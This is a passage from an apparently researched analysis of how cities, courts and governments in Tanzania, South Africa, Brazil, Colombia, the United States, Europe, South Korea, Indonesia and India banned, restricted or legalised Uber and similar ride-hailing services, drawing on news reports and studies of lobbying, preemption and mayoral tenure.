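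The commission cap may not have been Uber's main problem, because the regulator also doubled fares to 900 shillings per kilometre, according to an AFP report carried by African Insider. AFP puts the old commission at 33% and TanzaniaInvest puts it at 25%, so Uber would have received about 149 or 113 shillings per kilometre on the old fare of 450. Under the 15% cap, it would receive 135 shillings of the new fare. The driver's share would rise from at most 338 shillings to 765.

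So Uber could have earned about as much per kilometre as before if passengers had been willing to pay twice the price. Many would presumably have taken fewer rides. The order also scrapped booking fees. TechCabal's *Uber exits Tanzania as pricing rules squeeze ride-hailing model* notes that platforms change fares and bonuses to match the number of drivers to the number of passengers, which Uber could not do in its usual way once fares were fixed. Together, these rules were a de facto ban for Uber, though smaller rivals such as Ping and Little already charged 15%, according to Connecting Africa's *Uber restarts Tanzanian engines*.

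Nine months later, on 3 January 2023, the regulator raised the maximum commission to 25% and allowed booking fees of up to 3%, and Uber announced its return on 18 January, according to TanzaniaInvest's *Uber Resumes Services in Tanzania*. Uber's departure had worked as a bargaining move, but it had also deprived the drivers who had complained of one of their sources of work, which may have made the lower commission less attractive to them.

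Uber left Tanzania again on 30 January 2026. TanzaniaInvest's *Uber Exits Tanzania as Ride-Hailing Services Ended on 30 January 2026* notes that the company gave no detailed reasons. TechCabal connects the exit to Tanzania's pricing rules, but Uber had operated under the looser version of those rules for three years, so competition or a small market may also have mattered.

Applying these rules was far easier than clearing motorcycles from Lagos, because LATRA had to deal with only a handful of companies, whose prices anyone could check by opening an app. It did not rely on officers who might take bribes or leave their posts. A state may still have considerable power over the companies that organise informal drivers, even if it cannot control the thousands of drivers themselves.

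### Johannesburg: taxi operators as enforcers

In South Africa, incumbents tried to enforce a ban on ride-hailing, known there as "e-hailing", that the government had never imposed. These incumbents include minibus taxis, which carry passengers on shared routes, and metered taxis, which are closer to European cabs. Other operators treated e-hailing as illegal, according to *Ehailing Services* (2025) by the Department of Roads and Transport in Gauteng, the province that contains Johannesburg.

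Some of them acted on that belief violently. In July 2017 the transport minister condemned a series of attacks involving metered-taxi and Uber drivers and offered condolences to the families of the dead, according to SAnews' *Public urged to report taxi violence perpetrators* (2017). In August 2025 taxi operators killed one e-hailing driver and injured two others outside Maponya Mall in Soweto, a large township in Johannesburg, and residents responded with a major protest, according to BusinessTech's *Big changes coming for Uber and Bolt in South Africa* (2025).

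Violence of this kind deters drivers much as Germany's fines did, by making each trip a risk that the fare does not justify. But attackers don't need a court, and they can target a mall or taxi rank that matters to their own business. Drivers may then avoid places where they are legally free to go, and counts of formal bans don't include these private ones.

The government legalised e-hailing rather than prohibiting it, and the attacks, if anything, sped this up. Parliament passed an amended transport law in 2020, but the president sent it back over constitutional concerns, according to *E-hailing Services legitimised by new act despite industry's displeasure* (Mkwananzi, 2025). He signed a revised version in 2024, and the government published it with its regulations on 12 September 2025, weeks after the Soweto killing. A document from the Parliament of South Africa says the minister probably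 announced the new rules in response to that attack.

The law recognises e-hailing as a form of public transport and requires its drivers to hold operating licences, according to SAnews' *Department gazettes Transport Amendment Act, recognising e-hailing* (2025). People who operate illegally face a fine of about R100,000 or two years in prison, a transport department spokesman said in SABC News' *Transport Dept says new e-hailing regulations aim to improve safety*. Cars must carry branding so that the public can recognise them, though this also makes them easier for attackers to find. Drivers objected to the branding and the permits, according to TechCabal's *South Africa has passed a new e-hailing regulation*.

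Legal recognition has not ended the violence. In June 2026, in the province of KwaZulu-Natal, armed guards ordered an e-hailing driver to let out his female passengers, and someone reportedly shot at his tyres. A local taxi association had allegedly hired the guards, according to SAnews' *MEC condemns attack on e-hailing driver* (2026). The National Taxi Alliance condemned the attack, saying "We compete on service, not force", as quoted in Scott's *The National Taxi Alliance condemns viral e-hailing driver attack* (2026). The alliance's national leaders may mean this but be unable to control every local association.

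The new law depends on a licensing system that was already slow. By July 2026 Gauteng's taxi industry was in an escalating dispute with the province over delays in issuing operating licences, according to eNCA's *Licence delays fuel dispute between Gauteng govt, taxi industry* (2026). If e-hailing drivers face the same delays, some will be breaking the law because their licences haven't been issued yet. In June, officials in Tshwane, the municipality that includes Pretoria, had impounded 77 taxis and e-hailing cars. Both groups lacked valid operating licences, according to Cotterell's *77 taxis and e-hailing vehicles impounded in Tshwane* (2026).

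## Higher courts and governments that overruled local bans

A city's ban on a platform lasts only if state and national law permit it. When city councils in Brazil voted to prohibit ride-hailing, a national court overruled them. The Texas legislature likewise overruled Austin, which had required ride-hailing drivers to give fingerprints.

Each side prefers the level of government where it is stronger. Taxi firms work in one city, where the councillors know them. A platform that operates in hundreds of cities would rather win once, before a state government or a supreme court, than defend itself before every city council. But higher levels do not always favour the platform. German and Spanish judges applied national transport laws to UberPop and shut it down nationwide, including in any city whose council might have welcomed it.

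### Brazil: a constitutional right to compete

São Paulo's city council voted to ban ride-hailing apps in 2015, and the mayor, Fernando Haddad, signed the ban. Seven months later he issued a decree that licensed the same apps and charged them per kilometre driven. A state court then found the ban unconstitutional, and the council appealed to Brazil's Supreme Federal Court. Fortaleza, a large city in the north-east, banned the use of any private car for paid rides through an app in 2016.

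Brazil's Congress passed a law in March 2018, before the Supreme Court had ruled, that recognised app-based rides and let cities regulate them. The court took up the São Paulo and Fortaleza cases together that December but postponed its decision, according to Congresso em Foco's *STF analisa legalidade de aplicativos de transporte, mas adia decisão* (2018).

On 8 May 2019 the justices unanimously struck down Fortaleza's law. In the lead opinion, translated into English in the Supreme Federal Court's *Petition for Breach of Fundamental Precept 449* (2021), Justice Luiz Fux first argued that the city had no power to pass such a law. Brazil's constitution reserves transport, traffic and the conditions for practising a profession to the federal government. Congress may let the states legislate on specific points, but not the cities. A city therefore could not prohibit a service that federal law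 allowed.

That might have been enough to decide the case, but Fux went much further. The constitution also protects free enterprise and the freedom to choose an occupation, so a government that restricts either must show, with evidence, that the restriction is proportionate. Fortaleza had argued that its ban protected passengers' safety and guarded against a monopoly that could charge abusive prices. Fux replied that the apps had already narrowed the information gap that taxi regulation was meant to address. He also said that a city could manage its traffic without creating an oligopoly.

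Fux's third argument drew on Stigler's 1971 article for the idea that organised groups use the state to keep out competitors. He concluded that signs of such capture justify judges in reviewing a law, because judges are independent of political pressure. He wrote that owners of taxi licences earned extraordinary income from a scarcity the government had created, and that the state could not exclude newcomers to preserve it.

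Fux used a theory about why legislatures restrict entry as a reason to distrust Fortaleza's ban. Stigler's evidence for the theory from occupational licensing was weak, and Fux did not need to show how taxi owners had influenced the city's council. He also relied on a finding that the apps had not shrunk the taxi market, which could change as the apps grew. The argument about federal powers is stronger because it depends on neither the theory nor the finding.

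The national government was divided over Fortaleza's ban. Its lawyers defended the ban as consistent with federal transport policy, while the chief public prosecutor thought it unconstitutional. The Social Liberal Party, not Uber, brought the case, although Uber took part. The party wanted a ruling that would apply to every city without "endless" separate lawsuits. Fortaleza had already revoked its ban, so two justices thought the case should end, but the majority continued, partly because other cities had passed identical laws.

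Cities kept the power to regulate, and São Paulo has since used it against motorcycle rides. A state court had struck down the city's 2018 ban on motorcycle taxis because traffic law is federal, The Rio Times reported. In January 2025 DiDi offered such rides despite a newer city decree against them, according to Courthouse News. Uber also offered them, and the city fined it R$500,000.

Particle.news' *São Paulo Judge Halts R$500,000 Uber Fine Over Moto-App Ban*, an automated news summary, lists what followed. An appeals court found the decree unconstitutional in September 2025, and the city wrote new rules in December. In January 2026 a Supreme Court justice suspended some of these, including a requirement for commercial number plates. The justice left in place engine-size limits and compulsory training, according to Particle.news' *Moraes Partially Blocks São Paulo's App-Motorcycle Rules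 by Nixing Red Plate Demand*. A judge halted the fine in February. Although the city had lost most of these rulings, the companies had still not resumed the service. The city used delay to keep the service away, as Uber had used it to survive in Poland.

### Colombia and Cancún: what a court victory is worth

In Colombia the ban came from a national authority, the Superintendence of Industry and Commerce, which enforces competition law and can decide unfair-competition claims as a court would. In December 2019 it ruled for a taxi company, Cotech, and ordered Uber to stop. *Braking the platform*, a study of the dispute in Bogotá, argues that the city's regulation of public transport as one integrated system helped escalate the legal conflict until it ended in prohibition.

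Uber closed its service at the start of February 2020 and resumed it within three weeks. Under its new contract, the passenger rented a car that came with a driver, so Uber could argue that it no longer offered the transport service that the order covered. *Braking the platform* identifies Uber's response in Bogotá as an example of the "contentious compliance" that Valdez described in New York and Madrid.

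In June 2020 a Bogotá appeal court overturned the ban on Uber because Cotech had sued too late. Taxi Deutschland had lost its first injunction against Uber for much the same reason. The Bogotá court did not decide whether the service was lawful, and Colombia still had no ride-hailing law at the end of 2023. Uber could operate, but the ruling gave its drivers neither a licence nor a settled legal status.

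Legal permission helped drivers even less in Cancún, on Mexico's Caribbean coast. In January 2023 federal judges ruled that Uber did not need the concession that the state of Quintana Roo required of taxis. Taxi drivers responded by harassing Uber's drivers and blocking the road to the hotel zone, and the US embassy warned American citizens about the dispute. As in Johannesburg, drivers could work legally, but only at some personal risk. A higher court can overturn a local rule quickly, but it depends on local police to protect the people who rely on its ruling.

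### How American states took power from cities

*Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption* traces how Uber disregarded the taxi laws and then obtained separate rules. Those rules often came from a state legislature. American cities mostly have only the powers their state grants them, so a state can override a city's ride-hailing rules by passing its own law, which is called preemption.

Colorado passed the first state ride-hailing law in 2014. Within 18 months, more than half the states had nearly identical laws, according to *Uber Politics* (Rosebrook, 2019), a dissertation that tracked state policy from 2009 to 2018. By 2018, only Oregon had none.

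Not all of these laws took power from cities, and several dealt only with insurance. *State vs. Local Control at the Center of Legislative Debates* (Texas A&M Transportation Institute, 2017) counted 37 states that had removed some or all local authority by May 2017. *Uber and Lyft are lobbying states to prohibit local regulation* (Mobility Lab, 2018) counted 40 as of August 2017, of which 33 had done so explicitly and seven partially. *Uber State Interference* (Borkholder, Montgomery and colleagues, 2018) counted 41 as of January 2018, or about four in five states.

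Some states exempted their largest city. Philadelphia, Baltimore, Las Vegas and New York City kept specific powers, which allowed New York to cap Uber's cars in 2018. According to Mobility Lab, local governments in Alaska and Alabama may ban ride-hailing altogether but may not regulate or tax it. A town there that wants safer cars must therefore either ban the service or accept it without local rules. Illinois cities may not be less restrictive than the state, according to OnLabor's *State TNC and MC Legislation*.

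### Why the companies preferred the state capital

Companies said they needed uniform rules because a "patchwork" of local ones made it hard for drivers to work in neighbouring cities. The argument has some merit. The Texas A&M Transportation Institute gives the example of a driver who wants to pick up passengers in both Austin and San Antonio. But it found no clear sign that local rules had slowed the companies much nationally. Taxis in most states stayed under city rules. The patchwork argument has since also been made in disputes over state AI laws.

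Borkholder and colleagues, writing for two labour advocacy groups, offer a less flattering explanation. States, unlike most cities, help decide who counts as an employee. If Uber's drivers were employees, the company would owe them benefits and protections that experts expected to add about 30% to its operating costs. Half the states passed laws presuming or declaring that the drivers were not employees. Alaska's labour department told Uber in 2015 that it had to pay workers' compensation contributions, but the legislature overrode the department with a law in 2017.

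City officials also had long experience with taxis and heard regularly from taxi companies, drivers and disabled passengers. These groups had much weaker links with state legislators, many of whom knew little about the trade. Uber, by contrast, had 370 lobbyists in 44 states in 2016. Emails that Borkholder and colleagues obtained suggest that the company wrote or helped write the first drafts of bills in Oregon and Ohio. In Florida, a senator's staff sent Uber a draft they called "our Uber language".

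The Brazilian judges had suspected that taxi owners captured city councils. In these American cases, there is better evidence that the newcomer captured the state legislature. Moving a decision to a higher level of government can free it from one organised interest but expose it to another.

Borkholder and colleagues argue that Uber manufactured local crises, by breaking the rules or threatening to leave, so that states would step in. Rosebrook (2019), in *Who Governs What?*, tested a similar claim with data on state and local rules through 2018. States took power away from cities when the companies lobbied them, particularly in the year after a city had adopted restrictions. They did not respond to the arrival of ride-hailing itself or copy popular city rules. The lobbying result supports Borkholder and colleagues' account, although Uber may have lobbied hardest where it expected to win.

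Slow cities could lose their authority as well as hostile ones, and Atlanta lost its powers without having restricted ride-hailing. When Uber arrived in mid-2012, a city committee had already been reviewing the taxi rules for a year. The committee reported in 2013 without having discussed ride-hailing. *Uber Politics* recounts that the city had still adopted no new rules when Georgia passed a law in 2015 that removed the city's control of both taxis and ride-hailing.

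Rosebrook's explanation is that issues tend to go to the level of government that already handles something similar. Ride-hailing reached state legislators as a question about car insurance, which states regulate. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts model bills, circulated one for ride-hailing in 2014, and insurers and ride-hailing companies agreed on terms in 2015. Many states then added limits on city powers to laws that had begun as insurance measures. Home rentals looked like a matter of land use, so most states left them to cities. In her statistical models, party politics did little to explain which states acted.

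The companies did not always succeed. A bill in Oregon would have cancelled Portland's rules, including its requirements on data and wheelchair access. While the bill was pending, the New York Times revealed that Uber had used Greyball to evade officials, including Portland's. Mobility Lab reports that the disclosure effectively killed the bill. Legislators may find it harder to take powers away from a regulator when a company has just admitted evading it.

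### Austin votes, and Texas overrules it

UberX and Lyft launched illegally in Austin in the first half of 2014, and by that autumn the city had given them temporary permission. The dispute was over the permanent rules, which treated the companies much like taxis and required drivers to pass a fingerprint-based criminal record check. Uber added an option to its app that offered riders a horse and buggy, and called it "Kitchen" after Ann Kitchen, the councillor who chaired the transport committee.

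The companies then backed a replacement ordinance, which the council put to a public vote in May 2016. They spent $8.6 million on the campaign, or about $200 for each vote they received, according to Borkholder and colleagues. Voters kept the council's rules, and two days later both companies stopped operating in the city.

The theory of platform power does not easily explain the Austin vote, because most voters rejected the companies' terms even though they knew they might lose the service. One explanation is that people who like an app may not want the company behind it to write the law. Another is that some voters did not expect the companies to leave, since Uber had made a similar threat in Houston and stayed.

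The day after Austin's vote, a Republican state senator announced a bill to regulate ride-hailing across Texas. The legislature passed a statewide law, known as HB 100, in May 2017. Austin's mayor testified against it, as did officials or representatives from Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and El Paso. It replaced the ordinances of 20 cities, and Uber and Lyft returned to Austin within days. Borkholder and colleagues compare the two sets of rules:

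| Rule | Austin | Texas, from 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint check for drivers | Yes | No |
| City permit for drivers | Yes | No |
| Vehicle standards beyond the state inspection | Yes | No |
| Limit on drivers' hours | 12 in any 24 | None |
| Limit on surge pricing | Yes | No |
| Operating permit for the company | Yes | Yes, from the state |

Winning in the state capital also cost Uber and Lyft less. Together they spent between $2.1 million and $4 million on lobbying in Texas from January 2016 to June 2017 (the state publishes lobbying payments only as ranges). That is less than half of what they spent on the local vote, which they lost.

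In May 2017, before the state law passed, the Texas A&M Transportation Institute noted that ride-hailing companies were operating under the fingerprint rule in both Austin and Houston. Uber and Lyft had left Austin rather than accept its terms, but they lost little by staying away for a year because the state then removed the rule. The referendum would have given the city a stronger position if the companies had believed that the result was final.

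### Europe: what kind of business is Uber?

In 2014 Élite Taxi, a Barcelona taxi association, sued Uber over UberPop, and the Spanish judge asked the European Union's highest court whether Uber was an online service or a transport company. EU law lets online services operate in any member state and allows governments to restrict them only on narrow grounds, but it leaves most rules on local transport to each country. If the court had accepted Uber's claim to be an online service, many national bans would have been open to challenge.

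In December 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled that UberPop was a transport service because Uber did more than connect passengers with drivers who were already working. Its amateur drivers would not have offered rides without the app, and Uber set the maximum fare and decided who could drive. The judgment let each government choose whether to allow ride-hailing, so Portugal could legalise it in 2018 while Hungary kept it out.

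That freedom has limits, because EU law still protects a transport company's right to set up business in a member state. Barcelona's limit on hire cars conflicted with this right. After Spain abolished a limit of one hire-car licence for every 30 taxi licences in 2009, the number of hire cars rose sharply, according to Cuatrecasas' *The CJEU considers the ratio of 1 PHV / 30 taxis* (2023). Uber and its Spanish rival Cabify rely on these cars. Barcelona's metropolitan authority later required hire-car owners to hold a second, local licence, and restored the 1-to-30 limit for these local licences.

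Prestige and Limousine, a hire-car firm that already had permits valid throughout Spain, challenged both rules in Catalonia's high court, which referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union. Élite Taxi was among the defendants this time (*Prestige and Limousine*, 2023).

The court ruled that a city may require a second licence if it needs one to manage transport, traffic and public space or to protect the environment, and if it awards the licences on objective criteria that applicants know in advance. But it found the fixed ratio to be a disproportionate restriction. It also rejected the motive that taxi associations cared about most, ruling that ensuring "the economic viability of taxi services" could not justify the limit (quoted in Spain in English, 2023).

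Fux had reached almost the same conclusion in Brazil, where the court said cities could not prohibit the service. The European court, by contrast, rejected one reason for limiting it and one badly supported formula, but named other reasons a government could use. Wolters Kluwer's *The Taxi Sector Regulatory Protection Crashes with the ECJ Judgment in Case-50/21* pointed out that how much the taxi trade lost would depend on how Spanish regulators rewrote their rules.

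### Catalonia tries again

Later in June 2023, Spain's government offered a new reason for restricting hire cars with drivers (VTCs, in the Spanish abbreviation) when it issued a decree designating taxis a service of public interest. Catalonia built on this idea in a bill announced in September 2025, which calls taxis a structural service that complements public transport. Ara's *The law prioritizing taxis over VTCs reaches Parliament* reports that hire-car licences in the Barcelona area would not be renewed when they expired, and that the authorities would grant temporary permits only if taxis could not meet demand.

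The bill would remove most of the cars that the old ratio had tried to limit. Catalan News' *Taxi law limiting ride-hailing services clears first parliament vote* reports that the government expected roughly 600 of about 1,000 licences to lapse once the law took effect. Five parties, from the pro-independence centre-right to the far left, support the bill. The far-right party Vox tried to stop it, partly because it might conflict with EU law, but failed. Judges may well ask whether "public interest" is a different aim from protecting taxi incomes.

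The bill's supporters expected it to take effect in 2026, but more than 120 organisations and 21 city councils asked to speak about it, according to Diari Catalunya's *Taxi Law in Parliament*. Barna News' *VTC Firms Denounce Fast-Tracked Taxi Law* (2026) reported that hearings were still under way in November and that hire-car firms were complaining that parliament was rushing the hearings. Meanwhile, courts were admitting hire cars a few at a time, and in October rulings made Barcelona's taxi regulator provisionally authorise two more, according to Barna News' *Two VTC authorisations ordered in Barcelona* (2026).

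Governments may be on safer legal ground if they limit permits for environmental reasons, an option the European court left open. *Supreme Court backs limits on driver-hire permits* (Barna News, 2026) reported on 2 December that Spain's Supreme Court had upheld Andalusia's refusal to issue new hire-car permits in areas with poor air quality. Élite Taxi's spokesman, Tito Álvarez, called the ruling historic. But the measure exempts zero-emission vehicles, so a company with electric cars can still enter. A limit that courts uphold because it serves another purpose may protect taxi drivers less than they wanted.

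Álvarez had meanwhile proposed converting at least 1,700 hire-car permits around Barcelona into taxi licences for eight years. Many taxi drivers objected because more licences could reduce the value of their own. The association that had fought Uber at the EU court in Luxembourg was now proposing to admit its competitors to the taxi trade, perhaps because it doubted that a law to remove them would last.

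On 4 December the Catalan government froze new intercity licences for hire cars for a year or until the proposed law takes effect, according to elDiario.es' *Vuelve la guerra del taxi a Catalunya* (2026). The same measure extended the urban permits, so many of the cars that the law would remove can keep operating.

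## Elections and the number of drivers on each side: American cities, Seoul, Jakarta and Bengaluru

Five Catalan parties backed the taxi drivers, while most American state legislators backed Uber. Both groups had to face voters, so we cannot predict which side a politician will take just from their wish to be re-elected. Riders far outnumber taxi drivers, but few riders will choose a mayor because of an app, whereas a taxi driver may vote mainly on this issue. The platform's own drivers can vote too, and in some places there are enough of them to affect an election.

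### American mayors who were hard to replace

Paik, Kang and Seamans (2019), in *Entrepreneurship, innovation, and political competition*, recorded how American cities first responded to UberX between 2011 and 2015. They excluded vaguely defined regions from the 208 markets UberX had entered, which left 174 cities. Of these, 62 (36%) banned ride-hailing soon after Uber arrived.

That rate of resistance is much higher than Tzur's count of approvals suggests, but the two studies measured cities' responses at different times. A city could ban Uber in its first months and license it later, and Paik and colleagues acknowledge that some of the bans they counted were temporary.

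The team read 8,183 news articles, as well as court records and company announcements. They counted a ban if a city ordered the companies to stop, sued them, or fined or arrested their drivers. They also counted de facto bans, where new rules led Uber or Lyft to leave.

They were mainly interested in political competition, meaning how easily voters could remove the officeholders who decide. They measured it by the number of terms the mayor had been elected to when Uber arrived, reasoning that a mayor who keeps winning has little to fear from rivals. The average was two terms, though Joseph Riley of Charleston, South Carolina, was in his tenth.

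The study used a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a ban (the chance of a ban divided by the chance of no ban). It held constant the city's population, unemployment, crime, tourism and taxi revenue, the mayor's age and race, the year, and how early Uber had entered. Missing data reduced the sample to 149 cities.

Each extra term a mayor had won multiplied the odds of a ban by about 1.5, which would turn a 20% chance into 27%. In a city that was average in every respect, one more term added 4.4 percentage points. Paik and colleagues also matched cities whose mayors had won at least three terms with similar cities whose mayors had won one or two. The first group was 19 percentage points more likely to ban, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1 point to 40, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

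### Why a secure mayor might side with taxis

Mayors can usually sign or veto ordinances, and they often choose the officials who enforce them. Paik and colleagues propose that a mayor who could lose the next election has to consider the general public, which benefits from cheaper and faster rides. A secure mayor can disappoint riders without losing office, and has had years to get to know the owners of local taxi companies, who depend on the city's rules and can deliver votes in return for favorable ones.

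The researchers expected this to matter less in large cities, where consumer groups, experts and newspapers can expose a favour to the taxi trade. They also expected it to matter less where unemployment was high, because even a secure mayor would hesitate to turn away a company that offered work. The table shows their estimates for a mayor who had won four terms, with cities split at the median population (about 145,000) and unemployment rate (9.65%).

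| Type of city | Estimated chance of a ban | Effect of one more term |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 46% | +16 points |
| Larger | 11% | −1 point |
| Low unemployment | 45% | +12 points |
| High unemployment | 18% | +2 points |

The effect of a mayor's tenure therefore comes almost entirely from smaller cities. New York, Chicago, Philadelphia and Austin are all in the group of larger cities, where an extra term made almost no difference. The theory may explain a ban in a town of 80,000 people, but it does little to explain the famous disputes.

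The evidence for these two differences is also weaker than for the main result. Each narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance in the regression, although the gaps between the estimated curves were clear. The unemployment result could also arise because people with less money have more reason to want cheap rides.

Paik and colleagues ruled out several other explanations for the main result. No city held a mayoral election between Uber's arrival and the city's first response, so taxi firms could not have responded by getting a hostile mayor elected. The result also held without Charleston and Madison, which had the longest-serving mayors, and without the de facto bans. An Uber manager told them that the company had never considered taxi firms' political strength when choosing cities, so it probably did not avoid the places most likely to ban it.

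However, the number of terms a mayor has served is an indirect measure of political competition. A fourth-term mayor may ban Uber because he has no serious rival or because he has known the taxi owners for 15 years, and there is no way to tell which from the data. Winning margins might have helped, since a mayor's time in office doesn't always reflect how safe his seat is.

It is also unclear how much influence the mayors had over the bans. Many American cities have a weak mayor and a professional manager who runs the administration. If mayors' ties to taxi firms caused the bans, tenure should matter most where mayors are powerful. Paik and colleagues controlled for the form of government and found the same result, but they did not report whether tenure had a larger effect under strong mayors.

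Two of their other controls bear on Olson's theory. Bans were more likely where the average taxi company had higher revenue. For a given average, they were less likely where the whole trade was larger and so had more companies. A few large firms seem to have won more bans than many small ones, as Olson would expect. The researchers did not set out to test this, but the pattern suggests that the structure of the taxi trade mattered as well as how secure the mayor was.

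### Seoul: a ban 40 days before an election

South Korea restricts ride-hailing to licensed taxis, according to China Daily. UberX, which depended on private cars, closed in Seoul in March 2015. In late 2018 Kakao, which runs the country's main messaging app, tested a carpool service that let commuters give paid lifts. Taxi drivers went on strike, and one set himself on fire in protest. Kakao suspended the trial in January 2019.

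By then another service, Tada, had found a way around the law. Rental companies could not normally rent out cars with drivers, but to help tourism the government had made an exception for vans with 11 to 15 seats. From October 2018, Tada let people use an app to summon an 11-seat van with a driver for ordinary trips across the city. Passengers liked the roomy vans, and drivers could not refuse a ride. Buaeri's *In the End, 'Tada' Engine Stopped* reports that the fleet grew quickly from 300 vans to 1,500.

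In February 2019 an association of Seoul's owner-drivers filed a criminal complaint against Lee Jae-woong, who ran Tada's parent company, and Park Jae-wook, who ran its operator. There were large protests, and another taxi driver set himself on fire. In July the transport ministry proposed a compromise in which platforms would pay a contribution and operate under a cap on vehicles, but Tada objected that the proposal left too much uncertain. By the end of October, prosecutors had indicted both managers and a member of the ruling Democratic Party had introduced a bill to close the loophole. An investment of about 600 billion won then fell through, Buaeri reports.

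The bill allowed vans to be rented with a driver only for tourism, and only if the customer rented one for at least six hours, or picked it up or returned it at an airport or seaport. The Korea Times' *Lawmakers move to ban Tada's 'taxi business'* (2019) reports that customers at airports and seaports would also need a boarding pass. These conditions would make the service impractical for everyday trips such as going home from work.

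On 19 February 2020 the Seoul Central District Court acquitted Lee and Park under the existing law. Parliament changed the law on 6 March, when 168 of the 185 members present voted for the bill, 8 voted against and 9 abstained (Lee, *'Tada Ban Law' Finally Passed in National Assembly Plenary Session*). Park asked the president for a veto, citing the loss of 12,000 jobs, but did not get one. Tada closed its van service in April 2020. The Supreme Court upheld the acquittals in June 2023.

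The ministry denied that this was a ban and said that services based on rental cars could continue under the new system, as Yoo reports in *Car rental business can be operated within the regulated system*. They could continue only if the company was willing to pay the contribution, obtain a licence and accept limits on its fleet. For Tada, the law was a de facto ban. Chambers' *Korean transportation law amended to open way for taxi hailing platform businesses* predicted that it would encourage apps that summon ordinary taxis and rule out Tada's existing model.

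### Does Seoul contradict the American finding?

Members of parliament voted to close Tada 40 days before South Korea's general election on 15 April. The service had 1.7 million users, according to The Korea Times' *Setback to innovation* (2020). If politicians who fear for their seats look after riders, we would not expect them to close a popular service so soon before an election.

The Tada case counts against a simple reading of Paik and colleagues' theory, in which elections favour riders. It doesn't directly contradict their findings, because they measured how long mayors had been winning, not how soon they would next face the voters. Political competition can protect riders only if one of the competitors takes their side. According to Lee, in *National Assembly Deadlock Delays 'Tada Ban Law' Plenary Session Vote*, the ruling party and the main opposition party both supported the bill,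 so a Tada user who wanted to punish the government had no major party to turn to.

Taxi drivers were also well placed to influence an election. South Korea had roughly 250,000 taxis and 253 constituencies, or about 1,000 taxis per seat, and the drivers' families could vote too. Tada operated mainly in and around the capital. The taxi trade was also united, with two unions and two associations of taxi owners jointly welcoming the bill, as Lee reports in *Taxi Association "Welcomes Passage of 'Tada Ban Law'... Coexistence with Platform Industry"*. Korean owner-drivers were both drivers and licence owners, two groups whose interests often diverged in New York.

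American taxi drivers were probably a weaker voting bloc. Many were immigrants, and those without citizenship could not vote in most cities, so a mayor worried about reelection had more to gain from pleasing riders. If so, both cases fit the rule that politicians in danger of losing attend to whoever might change their vote over the issue. That may be riders or taxi drivers, depending on the place.

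### Jakarta: a ban that lasted a day

On 17 December 2015, Indonesia's transport ministry announced that ride-hailing apps were illegal. The minister, Ignasius Jonan, had signed the order in November, according to Inquirer's *Transport ministry in Indonesia bans ride-hailing apps* (2015). The order covered Uber, Grab and Gojek, an Indonesian platform best known for motorcycle taxis, or *ojek*. The ministry relied on a 2009 traffic law that did not recognise motorcycles as public transport.

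Taxi companies' shares rose sharply on Friday morning. Then President Joko Widodo wrote on Twitter that regulations should not burden the people and that he would summon the minister, Jonan, at once, according to China Daily's *Minister rebuked over ride-hailing crackdown* (2015). Less than an hour later, Jonan said the apps could continue until public transport improved, Coconuts reported.

Gojek had about 200,000 drivers and eight million customers at the time, according to ANTARA News' *Ojek service may continue to operate on temporary basis*. The driver figure is better supported. Digital News Asia's *Indonesia reverses ride-sharing ban after Jokowi and users say no* reported that Gojek's founder, Nadiem Makarim, also spoke of more than 200,000 drivers. The cabinet secretary gave the same figure when he explained why the president had stepped in, though he may have got it from the company.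 The eight million could include anyone who had installed the app, so Gojek may have had far fewer regular passengers.

The cabinet secretary's explanation is unusually direct evidence that numbers mattered. He said the minister had the authority to impose the ban, but the president had responded because so many people now used the service. He then gave the number of drivers. Widodo already had a connection with the drivers, having invited dozens of them to lunch at his palace a few months earlier.

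The next presidential vote was not until 2019, so an imminent election cannot explain the reversal. The 200,000 drivers were also few in a country with around 190 million voters. The president may have worried less about their votes than about the sight of so many people losing their work overnight. Jakarta's deputy governor also objected that the city could not possibly arrest them all.

Firman Noor, a political analyst, gave Reuters a different explanation in a report that China Daily carried. He said the president could not fully control his ministers. If he was right, the ban may never have been government policy, and Gojek had less opposition to overcome than it seems. Tulus Abadi criticised the reversal, though one might have expected the head of a consumer organisation to welcome it. He called it a tragedy because political pressure had overridden a passenger safety rule. ANTARA News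 quotes his objection that the president had looked to the public interest "instead of following regulations".

### Bengaluru: as many drivers on each side

Motorcycle taxis have had a harder time in Bengaluru, the capital of the Indian state of Karnataka, where they compete with three-wheeled auto-rickshaws, or autos. An expert committee advised the state against motorcycle taxis in 2019, but the government launched a scheme for electric ones in 2021 and withdrew it in 2024. SATHEE's *Crack Down on Errant Auto Drivers First Then Address Bike Taxis*, a study digest for students, attributes the withdrawal to protests by auto unions. A lawyer quoted in ThePrint's *Why Karnataka High Court reversed its own order* (2026) cites reasons including clashes between the two groups of drivers, breaches of the scheme's rules and women's safety.

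Meanwhile, ordinary petrol motorcycles had kept carrying passengers for Rapido, Uber and Ola. In April 2025 a judge of Karnataka's High Court ordered these services to stop until the state wrote rules for them. The court refused to suspend the order, and the services halted on 16 June. The state's politicians could have ended the court's ban at any time by writing the rules, but they did not.

A riders' association said the halt had affected 150,000 drivers across the state, according to Inc42's *Karnataka Bike Taxi Ban*. Riders staged a hunger protest in five cities and wrote to the chief minister, according to The Week's *Bike taxi ban in Karnataka* (2025). They also wrote to two national leaders of his party, the Congress, but none of the three replied to their first letters. Riders complained that auto unions had harassed about 100 of them to keep them from protesting at Freedom Park,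 the city's usual place for demonstrations, according to Inc42's *Karnataka Bike Taxi Drivers Urge Govt For Ban Reversal*.

In a petition to India's Supreme Court, five associations of auto and taxi drivers also put the drivers' number at about 150,000. Thyagarajan describes the petition in *Five Karnataka auto, taxi driver bodies move Supreme Court against HC verdict*. The associations argued that their members had to pay for permits, fitness tests, insurance and taxes and charge regulated fares, while motorcycle taxis faced no comparable requirements. Both counts come from interested parties. The riders' figure covers all of Karnataka and the drivers' figure covers only Bengaluru, so the incumbents may well have been the larger group.

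Passengers also had a stake. News Arena reported a claim by motorcycle-taxi riders that people in Karnataka had taken more than 80 million trips with them in the previous year, or about 220,000 a day. But the next state election was not due until 2028, and the government had little reason to expect passengers to still be angry by then. Auto drivers could protest immediately, and their unions had long experience of doing so. Many of the motorcycle-taxi riders were students and others who needed flexible work, which probably made them harder to organise.

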